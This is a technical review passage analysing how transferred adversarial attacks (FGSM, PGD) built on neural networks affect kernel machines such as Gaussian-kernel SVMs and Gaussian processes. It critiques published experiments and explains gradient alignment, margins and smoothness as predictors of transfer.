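Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) included a Gaussian-kernel SVM among their targets in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*. They fine-tuned VGG16, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and used it as the surrogate to make FGSM and ten-step PGD examples at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255.

The SVM's input was a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), a hand-designed description of the edges in an image, rather than the pixels themselves. A program converts the image to greyscale, divides it into small square cells, and records how strongly edges run in each of several directions in every cell. In the basic configuration, 64 cells and six directions give 384 numbers. Hsain and colleagues wanted to know whether such a coarse description would filter out a perturbation designed for a network.

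At a budget of 4/255, the Gaussian-kernel SVM's accuracy fell from 0.743 to 0.310 under FGSM and to 0.432 under PGD. Hsain and colleagues concluded that the features offered no inherent protection. FGSM also did more damage than PGD to the linear SVM, the nearest-neighbour classifier and the decision tree, in all eight configurations they tried.

However, they measured these accuracies on the same images they had used to train the classifiers. In cross-validation, which tests a model on images held out from its training, the Gaussian-kernel SVM's accuracy on unaltered images was only 0.334. It had memorised many of its training images and did poorly on new ones. The table compares the two measurements for the basic configuration:

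| Target | New images, unaltered | Training images, unaltered | FGSM, 4/255 | PGD, 4/255 | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-kernel SVM | 0.334 | 0.743 | 0.310 | 0.432 | 0.132 | 0.258 |
| Linear SVM | 0.413 | 0.420 | 0.274 | 0.325 | 0.177 | 0.272 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.269 | 0.543 | 0.304 | 0.370 | 0.139 | 0.259 |
| Decision tree | 0.234 | 0.352 | 0.208 | 0.234 | 0.149 | 0.200 |

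A kernel machine can lose a memorised answer whichever way the input moves. At a training point xᵢ, that point's own term in the score is αᵢK(xᵢ, xᵢ), which equals αᵢ for a Gaussian kernel. A change δ shrinks this term to αᵢ exp(−‖δ‖² / 2σ²). The shrinkage depends only on the length of δ, so random noise that moved the features equally far would weaken the term just as much. If the classifier depended on this term to get the image right, it may now get it wrong, whatever the direction of the surrogate's gradient.

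The SVM is 41 percentage points more accurate on training images than on new ones, and FGSM at 4/255 lowered its accuracy by 43 points. Losing the benefit of memorisation could therefore explain nearly all of the drop. Under PGD, the SVM was still more accurate on the attacked training images than on new, unaltered ones. The nearest-neighbour classifier has the same problem, because each unaltered training image is its own closest neighbour. At 4/255, this classifier was still more accurate under both attacks than in cross-validation.

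The linear SVM provides clearer evidence because it had memorised almost nothing. Its accuracy was 0.420 on training images and 0.413 on new ones, and the attacks at 4/255 lowered these to 0.274 and 0.325. The drops of about 15 and 9 percentage points are much smaller than the Gaussian-kernel SVM's, but memorisation can't explain them.

Some evidence at 8/255 suggests that attacks also transfer to the Gaussian-kernel SVM. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 0.132, about 20 points below its accuracy on new images and only slightly above the 0.1 expected from guessing. PGD reduced it to 0.258, about 8 points below its accuracy on new images. The perturbations therefore clearly did more than disturb memorised answers. But the SVM was less accurate on new images than the linear SVM, so even this evidence comes from a badly fitted kernel machine.

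Hsain and colleagues did not test random noise of the same size, so their results don't show how much of the remaining damage came from the attack's direction. HOG may be especially sensitive to noise because it normalises contrast locally. In a nearly uniform patch, such as clear sky, a few grey levels of change could create most of the measured edges. Consistent with this, normalising over larger blocks reduced the damage. With blocks of three by three cells, the Gaussian-kernel SVM's accuracy fell from 0.862 to 0.598 under FGSM and to 0.730 under PGD. The linear SVM's accuracy fell from 0.497 to 0.361 under FGSM and to 0.428 under PGD. These accuracies are also from training images.

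The comparison with transfer between networks has a similar flaw. With VGG16 as the surrogate, the accuracy of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, fell from 0.90 to about 0.77 under FGSM and 0.83 under PGD. Hsain and colleagues compared the FGSM result, a 14% relative fall, with falls of 17% to 31% for three models using HOG features, and argued that the features were no safer than a network. But AlexNet's accuracy on new images was 0.84, only 6 points below its training accuracy, so memorisation inflated its training accuracy much less than it did the Gaussian-kernel SVM's. PGD lowered AlexNet's accuracy by barely more than that 6-point gap.

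Hsain and colleagues used one surrogate and one dataset, and did not repeat the experiment with different random seeds. They did train a small neural network twice on identical HOG features, once for each budget, and its accuracy on unaltered training images was 0.485 in one run and 0.420 in the other. Differences of a few percentage points between configurations could therefore be due to chance, at least for that network.

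To check that the changes were hard to see, Hsain and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between original and attacked images at 8/255, which averaged about 0.83. But a change of at most 8/255 per pixel should give a value above 0.99 for a typical photograph. Either they calculated the similarity on something other than raw pixel values, or the attack changed the images by far more than the stated budget.

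### Gaussian processes and other nonlinear kernels

Gaussian process classifiers are another way to test nonlinear kernels. As in any kernel machine, the average score for an input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points. The classifier also estimates the uncertainty of that score, which, with a Gaussian kernel, grows as the input moves away from the training data.

In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks, linear and Gaussian-kernel SVMs, and Gaussian process classifiers on four two-class problems: detecting malware, detecting spam, and telling 3s from 8s and 1s from 9s in MNIST. The nonlinear kernel machines worked well on the digits. For 3s and 8s, the network was 98.6% accurate, the Gaussian-kernel SVM 97.4% and the Gaussian process 94.4%. They derived a one-step sign attack on the Gaussian process from the gradient of its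 kernel. They also tested the Gaussian process on examples made on the other models.

The results depended heavily on the data. Accuracy stayed very high on attacked malware samples, but the models misclassified many of the attacked 3s and 8s. At small budgets, most examples caused no errors. A strong result on one problem is therefore poor evidence about another, even with the same kinds of model.

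Grosse and colleagues also tried to use the Gaussian process's uncertainty to detect attacks. They rejected any input whose average score or uncertainty fell outside the range covering 95% of ordinary test inputs. The rule worked well on spam, except against an optimisation-based attack that searches for small changes over many steps. It gave mixed results for 1s and 9s and worked poorly for 3s and 8s and for malware. Low confidence might have helped detect attacks on Goodfellow and colleagues' RBF network, but this experiment suggests that it isn't a reliable warning sign for kernel machines.

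Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, tested a hybrid of the two kinds of model. They replaced the final layer of a small convolutional network with a Gaussian process that used a Gaussian kernel, and trained the whole model together. They then made FGSM examples on an ordinary version of the network, trained separately, and gave them to the hybrid.

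The hybrid made fewer errors on these examples than the network they came from, but this comparison favors the hybrid because the attack was computed on the network's own gradients. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore also tested a deeper convolutional network that, like the hybrid, had not been used to create the examples. It did about as well as the hybrid. This suggests that putting a kernel on top of a network protects it from transferred attacks no better than switching to a deeper network. The hybrid's predictions did become less confident as the perturbations grew, approaching equal probabilities for all ten digits when the perturbations were large.

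Surprisingly, the hybrid made more errors on examples made against the ordinary network than on FGSM examples made against the hybrid itself. An attacker with full access to a model can normally do at least as well as one without it, so the hybrid's own gradient must have been a poor guide to its weaknesses, which is a sign of gradient masking. Bradshaw and colleagues had suspected this might happen, since a Gaussian process is nonlinear and a direction that leads away from one class need not lead towards another. Goodfellow and colleagues' results show a much weaker sign of the same problem. Their adversarially trained maxout network misclassified 17.9% of its own FGSM examples and 19.6% of those made on the original network. A transfer test can expose weaknesses that a direct one-step attack misses.

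The hybrid is weak evidence about kernel machines that compare raw images. Its kernel compares features learned by a convolutional network, so the perturbation passes through that network first. The surrogate had the same convolutional design, so the attack may have worked mainly on the layers the two models had in common.

Other experiments have tested parts of the question:

- Han and Rubinstein made attacks on Gaussian-kernel SVMs and tried them on an RBF network. They allowed 15 gradient steps and counted a success if the target misclassified the image within those steps, which is more generous than testing a single finished example.
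- *Adversarial Attacks on Classifiers for Eye-based User Modelling* (2020) describes FGSM examples made on a Gaussian-kernel SVM for eye-tracking data. The target was a random forest, not a neural network.
- *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023) includes attacks in both directions between networks and SVMs, but the SVMs used a kernel derived from a trained network. Such a kernel is likely to share more with a network than a standard Gaussian kernel does.

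Demontis and colleagues also ran transfer experiments with both networks and Gaussian-kernel SVMs, mainly to learn why some attacks transfer better than others. Most of the remaining work on kernel machines doesn't test transfer. Yadav and colleagues published a large comparison of kernel machines and networks in 2026, but they attacked each model directly, by following its gradients or querying its outputs. They describe earlier research on the robustness of kernel classifiers as limited. There is especially little evidence on attacks from nonlinear kernel machines to networks, since Papernot and colleagues used a linear SVM and Hsain and colleagues tested only the opposite direction.

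### Shared weakness or plain distortion?

A high error rate on transferred examples may mean only that the attack has damaged the images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warned in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that this can happen under a common test of transfer, which lets the attack change each pixel by up to 16/255 and counts any wrong answer as a success. A perturbation that large can obscure what the image shows and lower the accuracy of many models, even if they share no particular weakness.

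The measured success of a transferred attack depends greatly on how it is tested. One experiment used 500 photographs that all the models had classified correctly. The surrogate was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and the targets were three other deep image models. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, the most effective of seven attacks fooled the targets 71.9% of the time on average. At 4/255, its success rate fell to 14.3%, although it still fooled the surrogate on 96.4% of the images. When the limit was 16/255 but the target had to choose a particular wrong class, the average success rate was 11.7%.

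The choice of surrogate had an even larger effect on ordinary PGD. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, PGD fooled the other models only 6.2% of the time. With an adversarially trained surrogate and the same budget, it fooled standard models 78.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues took this as further evidence that the common test can overestimate true transfer.

Their results don't prove that distortion caused most of the successes at 16/255, because a smaller budget would also weaken an attack that exploited a weakness shared by all the models. PGD on ResNet-50 had a success rate of 6.2% with the same budget as the more successful attacks, so a large perturbation isn't enough by itself. The type of change must matter too. A change could do more damage because it follows a direction to which all the models are sensitive or because it hides more of the object. Requiring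 a particular wrong class helps to separate these explanations, since general damage rarely pushes an image towards one chosen label. Random noise of the same size is a simpler check, but it can't rule out that an attack does more damage by hiding the object.

The MNIST experiments used much larger budgets. A limit of 0.25 is about 64/255, four times the budget that Wang and colleagues criticised for photographs. The two aren't directly comparable, because the altered digits remain legible, but a classifier trained only on clean digits may fail on any pattern of grey that strong. Papernot and colleagues did not compare their attacks with noise, so their error rates may reflect this general damage. It is a less likely explanation for Goodfellow and colleagues' agreement rates, because it would have to push different models towards the same wrong digit.

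In an MNIST experiment in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018), examples made by repeating FGSM on networks fooled SVMs more often than random perturbations did, but less often than examples made on other SVMs.

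## What determines how much of an attack carries over?

An attack computed on one model raises another model's loss to the extent that the two models' input gradients agree. For inputs with many dimensions, such as images, an attack raises the loss far more than random noise does, even when the gradients agree only weakly. Whether the target then misclassifies the image depends on how far the original image was from the target's decision boundary and how much the target's gradient changes between the original image and the altered one. In tests on handwritten digits, the gradients of neural networks and Gaussian-kernel SVMs agreed quite closely, and attacks transferred well in both directions.

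### The first-order rule

Let g be the target's input gradient at the original image and h the surrogate's. If the target's loss is close to linear over a change δ, it rises by about ⟨δ, g⟩, however the attacker chose δ. FGSM uses δ = ε · sign(h), so the target's loss changes by about

ε Σᵢ gᵢ · sign(hᵢ).

Each pixel adds ε|gᵢ| to the target's loss if the two gradients have the same sign there, and subtracts the same amount if they don't. If all the signs agree, the loss increases by ε‖g‖₁, the first-order maximum that a white-box attack on the target achieves.

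If the pixels where the surrogate's gradient has the same sign as the target's gradient g account for a share w of ‖g‖₁, the attack keeps a fraction 2w − 1 of its white-box effect. With a share of 0.6 it keeps a fifth, and with a share below a half it lowers the target's loss. The sizes of the surrogate's gradient entries don't matter, so a surrogate can badly misjudge the size of each pixel's effect and still be useful if it gets the signs right for the pixels that affect the target most.

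### Why weak alignment can be enough

Suppose, for example, that gᵢ and hᵢ at each pixel are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and correlation ρ, independently of the other pixels. Then the average of gᵢ · sign(hᵢ) is ρ times the average of |gᵢ|, so the transferred attack has ρ times the white-box effect. With many pixels, the gradient alignment (the cosine of the angle between g and h) is also close to ρ.

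With ρ = 0.2, an image of 784 pixels and a budget of 0.1, the two gradients have the same sign at each pixel with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, or about 56%, so they agree at roughly 442 pixels and disagree at 342. If s is the standard deviation of the target's gradient entries, the transferred attack raises the loss by about 12.5s. As in the earlier linear example, a white-box attack raises it by about 62.6s and random signs typically change it by 2.8s.

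The effect of a transferred attack grows in proportion to the number of inputs d, while the effect of noise grows only in proportion to √d. The ratio of the two is about 0.8ρ√d, where ρ is the correlation between the models' gradients. To have twice the typical effect of noise, a transferred attack needs a correlation of about 0.09 on an MNIST digit, but less than 0.01 on a colour photograph with 150,528 inputs. An attack can therefore transfer between two models even if their gradients are nearly perpendicular.

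In real gradients, neighbouring pixels often have similar entries, which makes the transferred effect vary more from image to image, and a few large entries can dominate the cosine. If g = (3, 1, 1, 1, 1) and h = (3, −1, −1, −1, −1), the alignment is 0.38, but FGSM lowers the target's loss by ε because four of the five signs are wrong, while a plain gradient step along h would raise the loss. Alignment is therefore only a rough guide to how well FGSM transfers. The exact first-order measure is the weighted share of matching signs.

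### The margin

An attack that raises the loss causes an error only if it overcomes the image's margin. To first order, a transferred attack that keeps a fraction ρ of the white-box effect needs 1/ρ times the white-box budget to overcome the same margin, or five times the budget at ρ = 0.2.

In the earlier example of a linear classifier, scores had a typical size of 28s. If they follow a Gaussian distribution and the classifier gets every unaltered image right, a budget of 0.1 gives these error rates:

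| Change to the image | Typical shift in the score | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| White-box FGSM | 62.6s | 97% |
| Transferred FGSM, ρ = 0.2 | 12.5s | 34% |
| Random signs | 2.8s | 3% |

A correlation of 0.2 makes the attack about ten times as effective as noise, but it fails on two images in three. Doubling the budget would raise its success rate to about 63%. Differences in budgets and margins could explain much of the variation between published transfer rates, even if the models' gradients were equally well aligned.

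### Networks and Gaussian-kernel SVMs on digits

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the same rule for several norms. Under the ℓ2 norm, the best first-order attack on the surrogate is a step of length ε along h, which changes the target's loss by

ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between g and h. The formula separates the target's sensitivity, ‖g‖₂, from the gradient alignment, cos θ.

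They added a third factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss. To measure it, they retrained the surrogate on different samples from the same source and calculated the variance of its loss at a given point. This variance doesn't appear in the formula, so it can affect a one-step attack only by changing the alignment. An iterative attack can also climb to a local peak in the surrogate's loss that exists only because of the particular images in its training set.

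In their main experiment, Demontis and colleagues trained models to tell 8s from 9s in MNIST. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on up to 5,900 different ones, without querying the target, and repeated this with ten splits of the data. The models were linear SVMs, Gaussian-kernel SVMs, logistic regression, ridge regression, random forests, and networks with two hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Each had a weakly regularised version and a strongly regularised one, whose complexity was more tightly limited during training.

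The attack was iterative and usually took about a hundred steps to converge, so the results are not direct evidence about FGSM. It capped the Euclidean length of the change at 5. A change of length 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels alters each pixel by about 0.036, and a change of length 5 alters each by about 0.18.

The table gives the targets' error rates on attacks transferred between networks and Gaussian-kernel SVMs, with surrogates trained on all 5,900 images. "Weak" and "strong" refer to regularisation. These targets misclassified 1% to 2% of unaltered digits.

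| Surrogate | Target | Alignment | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 5 | White-box, length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, weak | SVM, weak | 0.57 | 5% | 40% | 98% | 81% |
| Network, weak | SVM, strong | 0.67 | 5% | 33% | 98% | 66% |
| Network, strong | SVM, weak | 0.67 | 7% | 52% | 100% | 81% |
| Network, strong | SVM, strong | 0.79 | 7% | 47% | 100% | 66% |
| SVM, weak | Network, weak | 0.58 | 10% | 56% | 99% | 90% |
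| SVM, weak | Network, strong | 0.66 | 11% | 48% | 98% | 73% |
| SVM, strong | Network, weak | 0.66 | 14% | 69% | 100% | 90% |
| SVM, strong | Network, strong | 0.78 | 14% | 60% | 100% | 73% |

This is much better evidence on nonlinear kernel machines than Hsain and colleagues' experiment with edge features. The SVMs worked directly on pixels, classified new digits accurately, and served as both surrogates and targets. At a length of 2, the transferred attacks caused about half to four-fifths as many errors as white-box attacks on the same target.

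Demontis and colleagues did not compare the attacks with random noise, but general damage to the images can't explain the results at length 5. They attacked both 8s and 9s, so a target that could no longer tell the digits apart would be wrong about half the time. A target that was wrong on 98% or more must have systematically mistaken 8s for 9s and 9s for 8s.

However, general damage could explain the results for random forests. The forests misclassified between 43% and 54% of the digits at a length of 1, whichever surrogate the attack came from. When the researchers inspected the trees, they found one that classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002. Almost any change to the whole image could push a pixel across a threshold like that.

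Attacks from SVMs to networks usually worked better than attacks in the opposite direction. The alignment was almost the same both ways, so the difference probably came from the targets. For example, the strongly regularised SVM and the weakly regularised network had an alignment of about 0.66 in each direction, so a transferred attack of length 2 should have worked roughly as well as a white-box attack of length 1.3. Under the transferred attacks, the network misclassified 69% of the examples and the SVM 33%. Both rates lie between the target's white-box error rates at lengths 1 and 2.

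These SVMs had a bandwidth of about 7.1, larger than any change the attack could make, so a linear approximation should work reasonably well. Demontis and colleagues varied the strength of regularisation but not the bandwidth, so they did not test the narrow kernels whose gradients sent Han and Rubinstein's attacks in the wrong direction.

### How well alignment predicts transfer

Across all pairs of models with gradients, Demontis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between alignment and the ratio of the transferred error rate to the white-box error rate, for perturbations of length 1. At length 5, alignment had a correlation of 0.99 with the similarity between the perturbations computed on the surrogate and on the target. The cosine at the original image thus predicted well how similar the two models' perturbations would be after many attack steps.

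Regularisation mattered more than the type of model. Two weakly regularised linear SVMs trained on different images had an alignment of 0.14, well below that between any network and a Gaussian-kernel SVM. With strong regularisation, the alignment was 0.88. An attacker can therefore do worse with a surrogate of the same type as the target than with a well-regularised surrogate of a different type.

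Linear SVMs are also a good test of the first-order rule because their scores have no curvature. With an alignment of 0.14, a transferred attack of length 5 should have about the same effect as a white-box attack of length 0.7, ignoring clipping. The transferred attack fooled the weakly regularised target on 83% of the digits, while a white-box attack of length 1 fooled it on 96%.

Averaged over all the targets, stronger regularisation made every type of surrogate more effective. These are the error rates at length 2:

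| Surrogate | Weak regularisation | Strong regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 22% | 69% |
| Gaussian-kernel SVM | 57% | 68% |
| Network | 56% | 66% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 51% |
| Ridge regression | 21% | 43% |

Demontis and colleagues attribute the improvement to smoother, more stable loss surfaces. Better alignment explains it more precisely for the linear models, because their scores are perfectly smooth with or without regularisation. Weakly regularised linear SVMs trained on different images fit different quirks of those images.

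Stronger regularisation also made the targets harder to fool. A white-box attack of length 1 fooled the weakly regularised linear SVM on 96% of the digits and the strongly regularised one on 19%. The rates were 31% and 21% for networks, and 17% and 10% for Gaussian-kernel SVMs. Within each type, the less vulnerable version had smaller input gradients.

Demontis and colleagues warn that comparing gradient sizes between types of model can mislead. The weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients, but it wasn't the most vulnerable model. Multiplying a model's score by ten makes its gradient and every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction. The ratio of the margin to the gradient's size is unaffected by this scaling, and it estimates how far the image is from the decision boundary.

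A second experiment used DREBIN, a collection of Android apps labelled as malicious or legitimate. Each input consisted of 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests a certain permission. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but not remove any, since removing one might break the app. At the chosen thresholds, the detectors wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate apps.

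With 30 added features and surrogates trained on the full data, attacks crafted on networks evaded the Gaussian-kernel SVMs 39% to 70% of the time, and attacks crafted on the SVMs evaded the networks 62% to 90% of the time. Without an attack, these targets missed 5% to 11% of the malicious apps. The correlation between alignment and the ratio of transferred to white-box success was 0.69, lower than for digits. That may be partly because the attack changed only a few selected features, while the cosine is computed over all features.

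Ridge regression was an exception. The Gaussian-kernel SVMs had an alignment of only 0.04 to 0.20 with the ridge models, and attacks crafted on the SVMs evaded the ridge models 14% to 20% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. Training two models on the same kind of data therefore doesn't guarantee that they will have similar gradients.

### When the target's gradient changes

The first-order rule uses the target's gradient only at the original image. *TRS* (Yang et al., 2021) calls a model β-smooth if the gradient of its loss changes by at most β per unit of distance, so a linear model has β = 0. Over a step of Euclidean length r, the change in a β-smooth loss differs from the first-order prediction by at most βr²/2.

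Curvature is a bigger threat to transferred attacks than to white-box ones because transferred attacks have a smaller linear effect. With an alignment of 0.2, the linear effect of a plain gradient step is a fifth of its white-box size, but the possible error from curvature is unchanged. Curvature can therefore cancel the linear effect at a fifth of the step length needed to cancel it in a white-box attack. Curvature can also help the attack, since the bound limits the size of the error but not its direction.

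Yang and colleagues used smoothness to derive lower and upper bounds on the probability of transfer. They count an attack as transferring only if both models classify the original image correctly and both misclassify the altered one. In the targeted version, both models must assign the altered image to the attacker's target class.

Their lower bound has the form C − k√(1 − S), where S is the smallest cosine between the two models' loss gradients over all inputs and labels. C and k depend on the models' error rates, on how reliably the attack fools the surrogate, on the losses it must overcome, and on β. A larger S or a smaller β raises the bound. If the gradients are similar everywhere and don't change much over a step, an attack that fools the surrogate must often fool the target too.

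The upper bound for targeted attacks is

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S̄)/2)) − βε²).

ε is the maximum Euclidean length of the change, ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on unaltered data, and B is the largest size of either model's gradient. S̄ is the largest cosine between their gradients, and ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model gives the attacker's class on any unaltered input. The bound holds only if the denominator is positive, and it is lowest for accurate, smooth models with small, dissimilar gradients.

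If θ is the angle between two gradients, the square root √((1 + cos θ)/2) equals cos(θ/2), which is the progress a step makes on both models if it splits the angle between them. For perpendicular gradients this is 0.71, so making identical gradients perpendicular reduces the factor in brackets only from 2 to 1.71. The bound covers any change that fools both models, including one aimed at both, so it overstates the threat from an attacker who sees only the surrogate.

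Neither bound is likely to give useful numbers for real models. Even if the attack always fools the surrogate and neither model makes ordinary errors, the lower bound is above zero only if S exceeds 0.5. Because S is the minimum over all inputs, a single image with poorly aligned gradients is enough to make the lower bound useless. One ambiguous image can also make ℓ_min so small that the upper bound no longer applies. The theorems are more useful for showing that alignment has less predictive value when β is large.

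Yang and colleagues tested this idea with ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks. They trained one ensemble to make its members' gradients perpendicular, and another to also keep each gradient small everywhere near each training image. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, the ensemble trained only for perpendicular gradients classified 66.2% of FGSM examples correctly but none of the examples from a 50-step PGD attack. The ensemble also trained for small gradients classified 95.6% of the FGSM examples and 93.0% of the PGD examples correctly.

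Perpendicular gradients at the original image evidently don't stop an attack that can follow the gradients as they change. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from smoothness, because the extra training penalty also directly reduces the size of the gradients, and smaller gradients protect a model even if its curvature stays the same. The attacks were also white-box attacks on whole ensembles, so they test transfer between the members only indirectly.

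### Smooth and adversarially trained surrogates

Smoothness may help explain why attacks from regularised surrogates transfer better, but more smoothing does not always help. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) used adversarially trained networks as surrogates for attacks on ordinary networks. Adversarial training with small perturbations improved transfer, but training with large ones made it worse.

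Zhang and colleagues measured each surrogate's curvature and its alignment with the targets. As the training budget rose from zero, curvature fell quickly and then levelled off, while alignment declined steadily. The gain in smoothness outweighed the loss of alignment only when the training budget was small. They suggest that alignment falls because the surrogate, unlike the target, learns from altered images.

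Results with other training methods also suggest that smoothness alone isn't enough. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be less certain of the correct class, reduced curvature but also reduced alignment. In attacks from ResNet18 to VGG16, two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowered the success rate of PGD with a budget of 4/255 from 42.3% to about 28%. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, lowered it to 10.8% at its strongest setting.

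Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network so that small changes to its weights hardly affect its loss, had the opposite effect. It smoothed ResNet18 with respect to the input less than a direct penalty on the input gradient did, but it improved alignment more. Attacks made on the SAM-trained network succeeded against VGG16 64.3% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the direct penalty. Combining SAM with a penalty on how strongly the network's outputs respond to the input raised the rate to 70.1%. On a set of larger photographs, SAM usually did worse than the penalties on their own, so the best balance between smoothness and alignment depends on the data.

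Alignment between these networks was surprisingly low. The average cosine between ordinary ResNet18 and VGG16 networks was 0.141, but PGD transferred 71.4% of the time with a budget of 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so in the Gaussian illustration a correlation of 0.141 makes a sign step about six times as effective as noise. The best combined training method raised the alignment to only 0.219. The network–SVM pairs in Demontis and colleagues' digit experiment were far better aligned, but the networks were small and the task was much simpler.

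As the attack's budget grew, smoothness became a better predictor of transfer and alignment a worse one. With VGG16 as the target, the correlation between alignment and success fell from 0.92 at 4/255 to 0.82 at 16/255, while the correlation for smoothness rose from 0.61 to 0.77. The first-order rule would suggest this, since the gradient at the original image describes a smaller fraction of a longer path. However, Zhang and colleagues used iterative attacks. In a one-step attack, the surrogate's curvature can matter only through alignment, so smoothness may be a weaker predictor for FGSM.

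Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested adversarially trained surrogates on a wider range of architectures. They made attacks on four small image models and applied them to eight larger ones, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. The adversarial training used a perturbation budget of only 2/255. The attack was iterative, with a budget of 16/255, and averaged the gradient over progressively brighter versions of the image.

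Awad and colleagues report the targets' accuracy under attack and conclude that transfer is strongest between two adversarially trained models. But the adversarially trained targets were also less accurate on unaltered images, which changes the comparison:

| Surrogate | Target | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 45.4 |
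| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 16.2 |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% | 51.7 |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.2% | 51.2 |

Attacks from adversarially trained surrogates lowered accuracy by the same number of points on both kinds of target. The adversarially trained targets still lost a larger share of their starting accuracy, 80% compared with 66% for the ordinary targets. The clearest difference is in the second row, where attacks from ordinary surrogates lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained targets by only 16 points. A target that resists these attacks may therefore remain vulnerable to attacks from a better surrogate.

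Adversarial training often made a surrogate less effective when the target was an ordinary model from the same family. Attacks from an ordinary DenseNet121 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet201, a deeper version of the same network, to 8.5%, while attacks from an adversarially trained DenseNet121 reduced it to 12.0%. For a pair of EfficientNets, one small and one large, the corresponding figures were 14.4% and 22.9%. Models this similar probably have well-aligned gradients already, so the alignment lost through adversarial training may hurt the attack more than the added smoothness helps it.

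## Why would such different models share weak directions?

Gradient alignment measures how much two models share weak directions, but it doesn't explain why they share them. A neural network and a kernel machine most likely do so because both learn from the same data, and some directions separate the classes for almost any model that fits the data. In some versions of this explanation, the models share a nearly linear part. In others, both depend on the positions of the classes or on faint patterns that predict the label. A newer explanation attributes the shared directions to the way networks compress their internal representations, but it hardly applies to an ordinary kernel machine, which learns no representation.

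### A shared linear part

A Gaussian-kernel machine turns into a linear classifier as its bandwidth grows, provided its weights sum to zero. When σ is much larger than the distances between the points, the kernel is approximately

K(x, xᵢ) ≈ 1 − ‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ².

The squared distance expands to ‖x‖² − 2⟨x, xᵢ⟩ + ‖xᵢ‖². The score multiplies each kernel value by αᵢ and adds them up. The 1 and the ‖x‖² are the same for every training example, so they cancel if Σαᵢ = 0, which leaves

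f(x) ≈ ⟨x, Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ⟩ / σ² − Σᵢ αᵢ‖xᵢ‖² / 2σ².

This is a linear score with weight vector Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ / σ², plus a constant. Training an SVM with a constant term forces the αᵢ to sum to zero. If they summed to a nonzero number A, the ‖x‖² term would remain and the decision boundary would be a sphere centred on Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ / A.

The earlier machine with training points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) meets the condition, and its limiting gradient points along the first coordinate. At the input (0.5, 0.3), the second entry of the gradient is 18% as large as the first when σ = 1, 1.7% when σ = 3 and 0.15% when σ = 10. FGSM still moves the second coordinate by the full budget, because it uses only the sign of each entry, but with a wide kernel this hardly affects the score.

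The calculation holds the weights fixed, but training refits them for each bandwidth. The slope of the score shrinks like 1/σ², so the weights must grow like σ² to keep the score at a useful size. The next term in the approximation shrinks like 1/σ⁴, so it still approaches zero even with the larger weights. In *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel*, Keerthi and Lin analysed what happens when the bandwidth and the penalty for training errors become very large or very small. They concluded that anyone who searches both settings fully does not need to try a linear SVM as well.

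Weights that grow faster can keep the score curved. Suppose the training points −1, 0 and 1 on a line have labels +1, −1 and +1, and the machine must match them exactly. No linear score fits these labels, but weights of about 2σ⁴, −4σ⁴ and 2σ⁴ produce a score that does, and it approaches the parabola 2x² − 1 as σ grows. *Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* (2022) shows more generally that regression with a Gaussian kernel tends to polynomial regression as the kernel widens. A wide kernel therefore makes a machine nearly linear only if a linear score fits the labels fairly well or training limits the size of the weights.

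The Laplacian kernel has a different limit. For large σ it is about 1 − ‖x − xᵢ‖/σ, and if the weights stay fixed the gradient approaches

(1/σ) Σᵢ αᵢ (xᵢ − x) / ‖xᵢ − x‖.

The kernel machine's gradient depends on the input x at any kernel width. It points roughly along Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ only where the training points are all about equally far from x.

Neural networks also seem to have a linear part, which they learn first. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on two-class tasks and compared them with linear classifiers during training. They measured what share of the information a network's answers gave about the correct labels was already supplied by the linear classifier's answers. On MNIST, with digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, this share was 79% when the network first matched the linear classifier's performance,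 compared with 52% for a random classifier of the same accuracy. On two tasks made from CIFAR-10, the shares were 80% and 74%, compared with 31% and 2% for random classifiers. The networks retained this linear part even after they had fitted every training image.

However, these figures describe the models' answers on ordinary images, and an attack moves an image away from the ordinary ones. In one of Nakkiran and colleagues' small examples, the network agreed closely with a linear classifier on the data, but its decision boundary was strongly curved away from the data. Two models can also agree on every image yet have different gradients. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, so a model's weights there don't affect its answers but still appear in its gradient. On harder tasks, the linear part explains little of what the network eventually learns. On one of the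 CIFAR-10 tasks, the best linear classifier was about 58% accurate, while an 18-layer network exceeded 90%.

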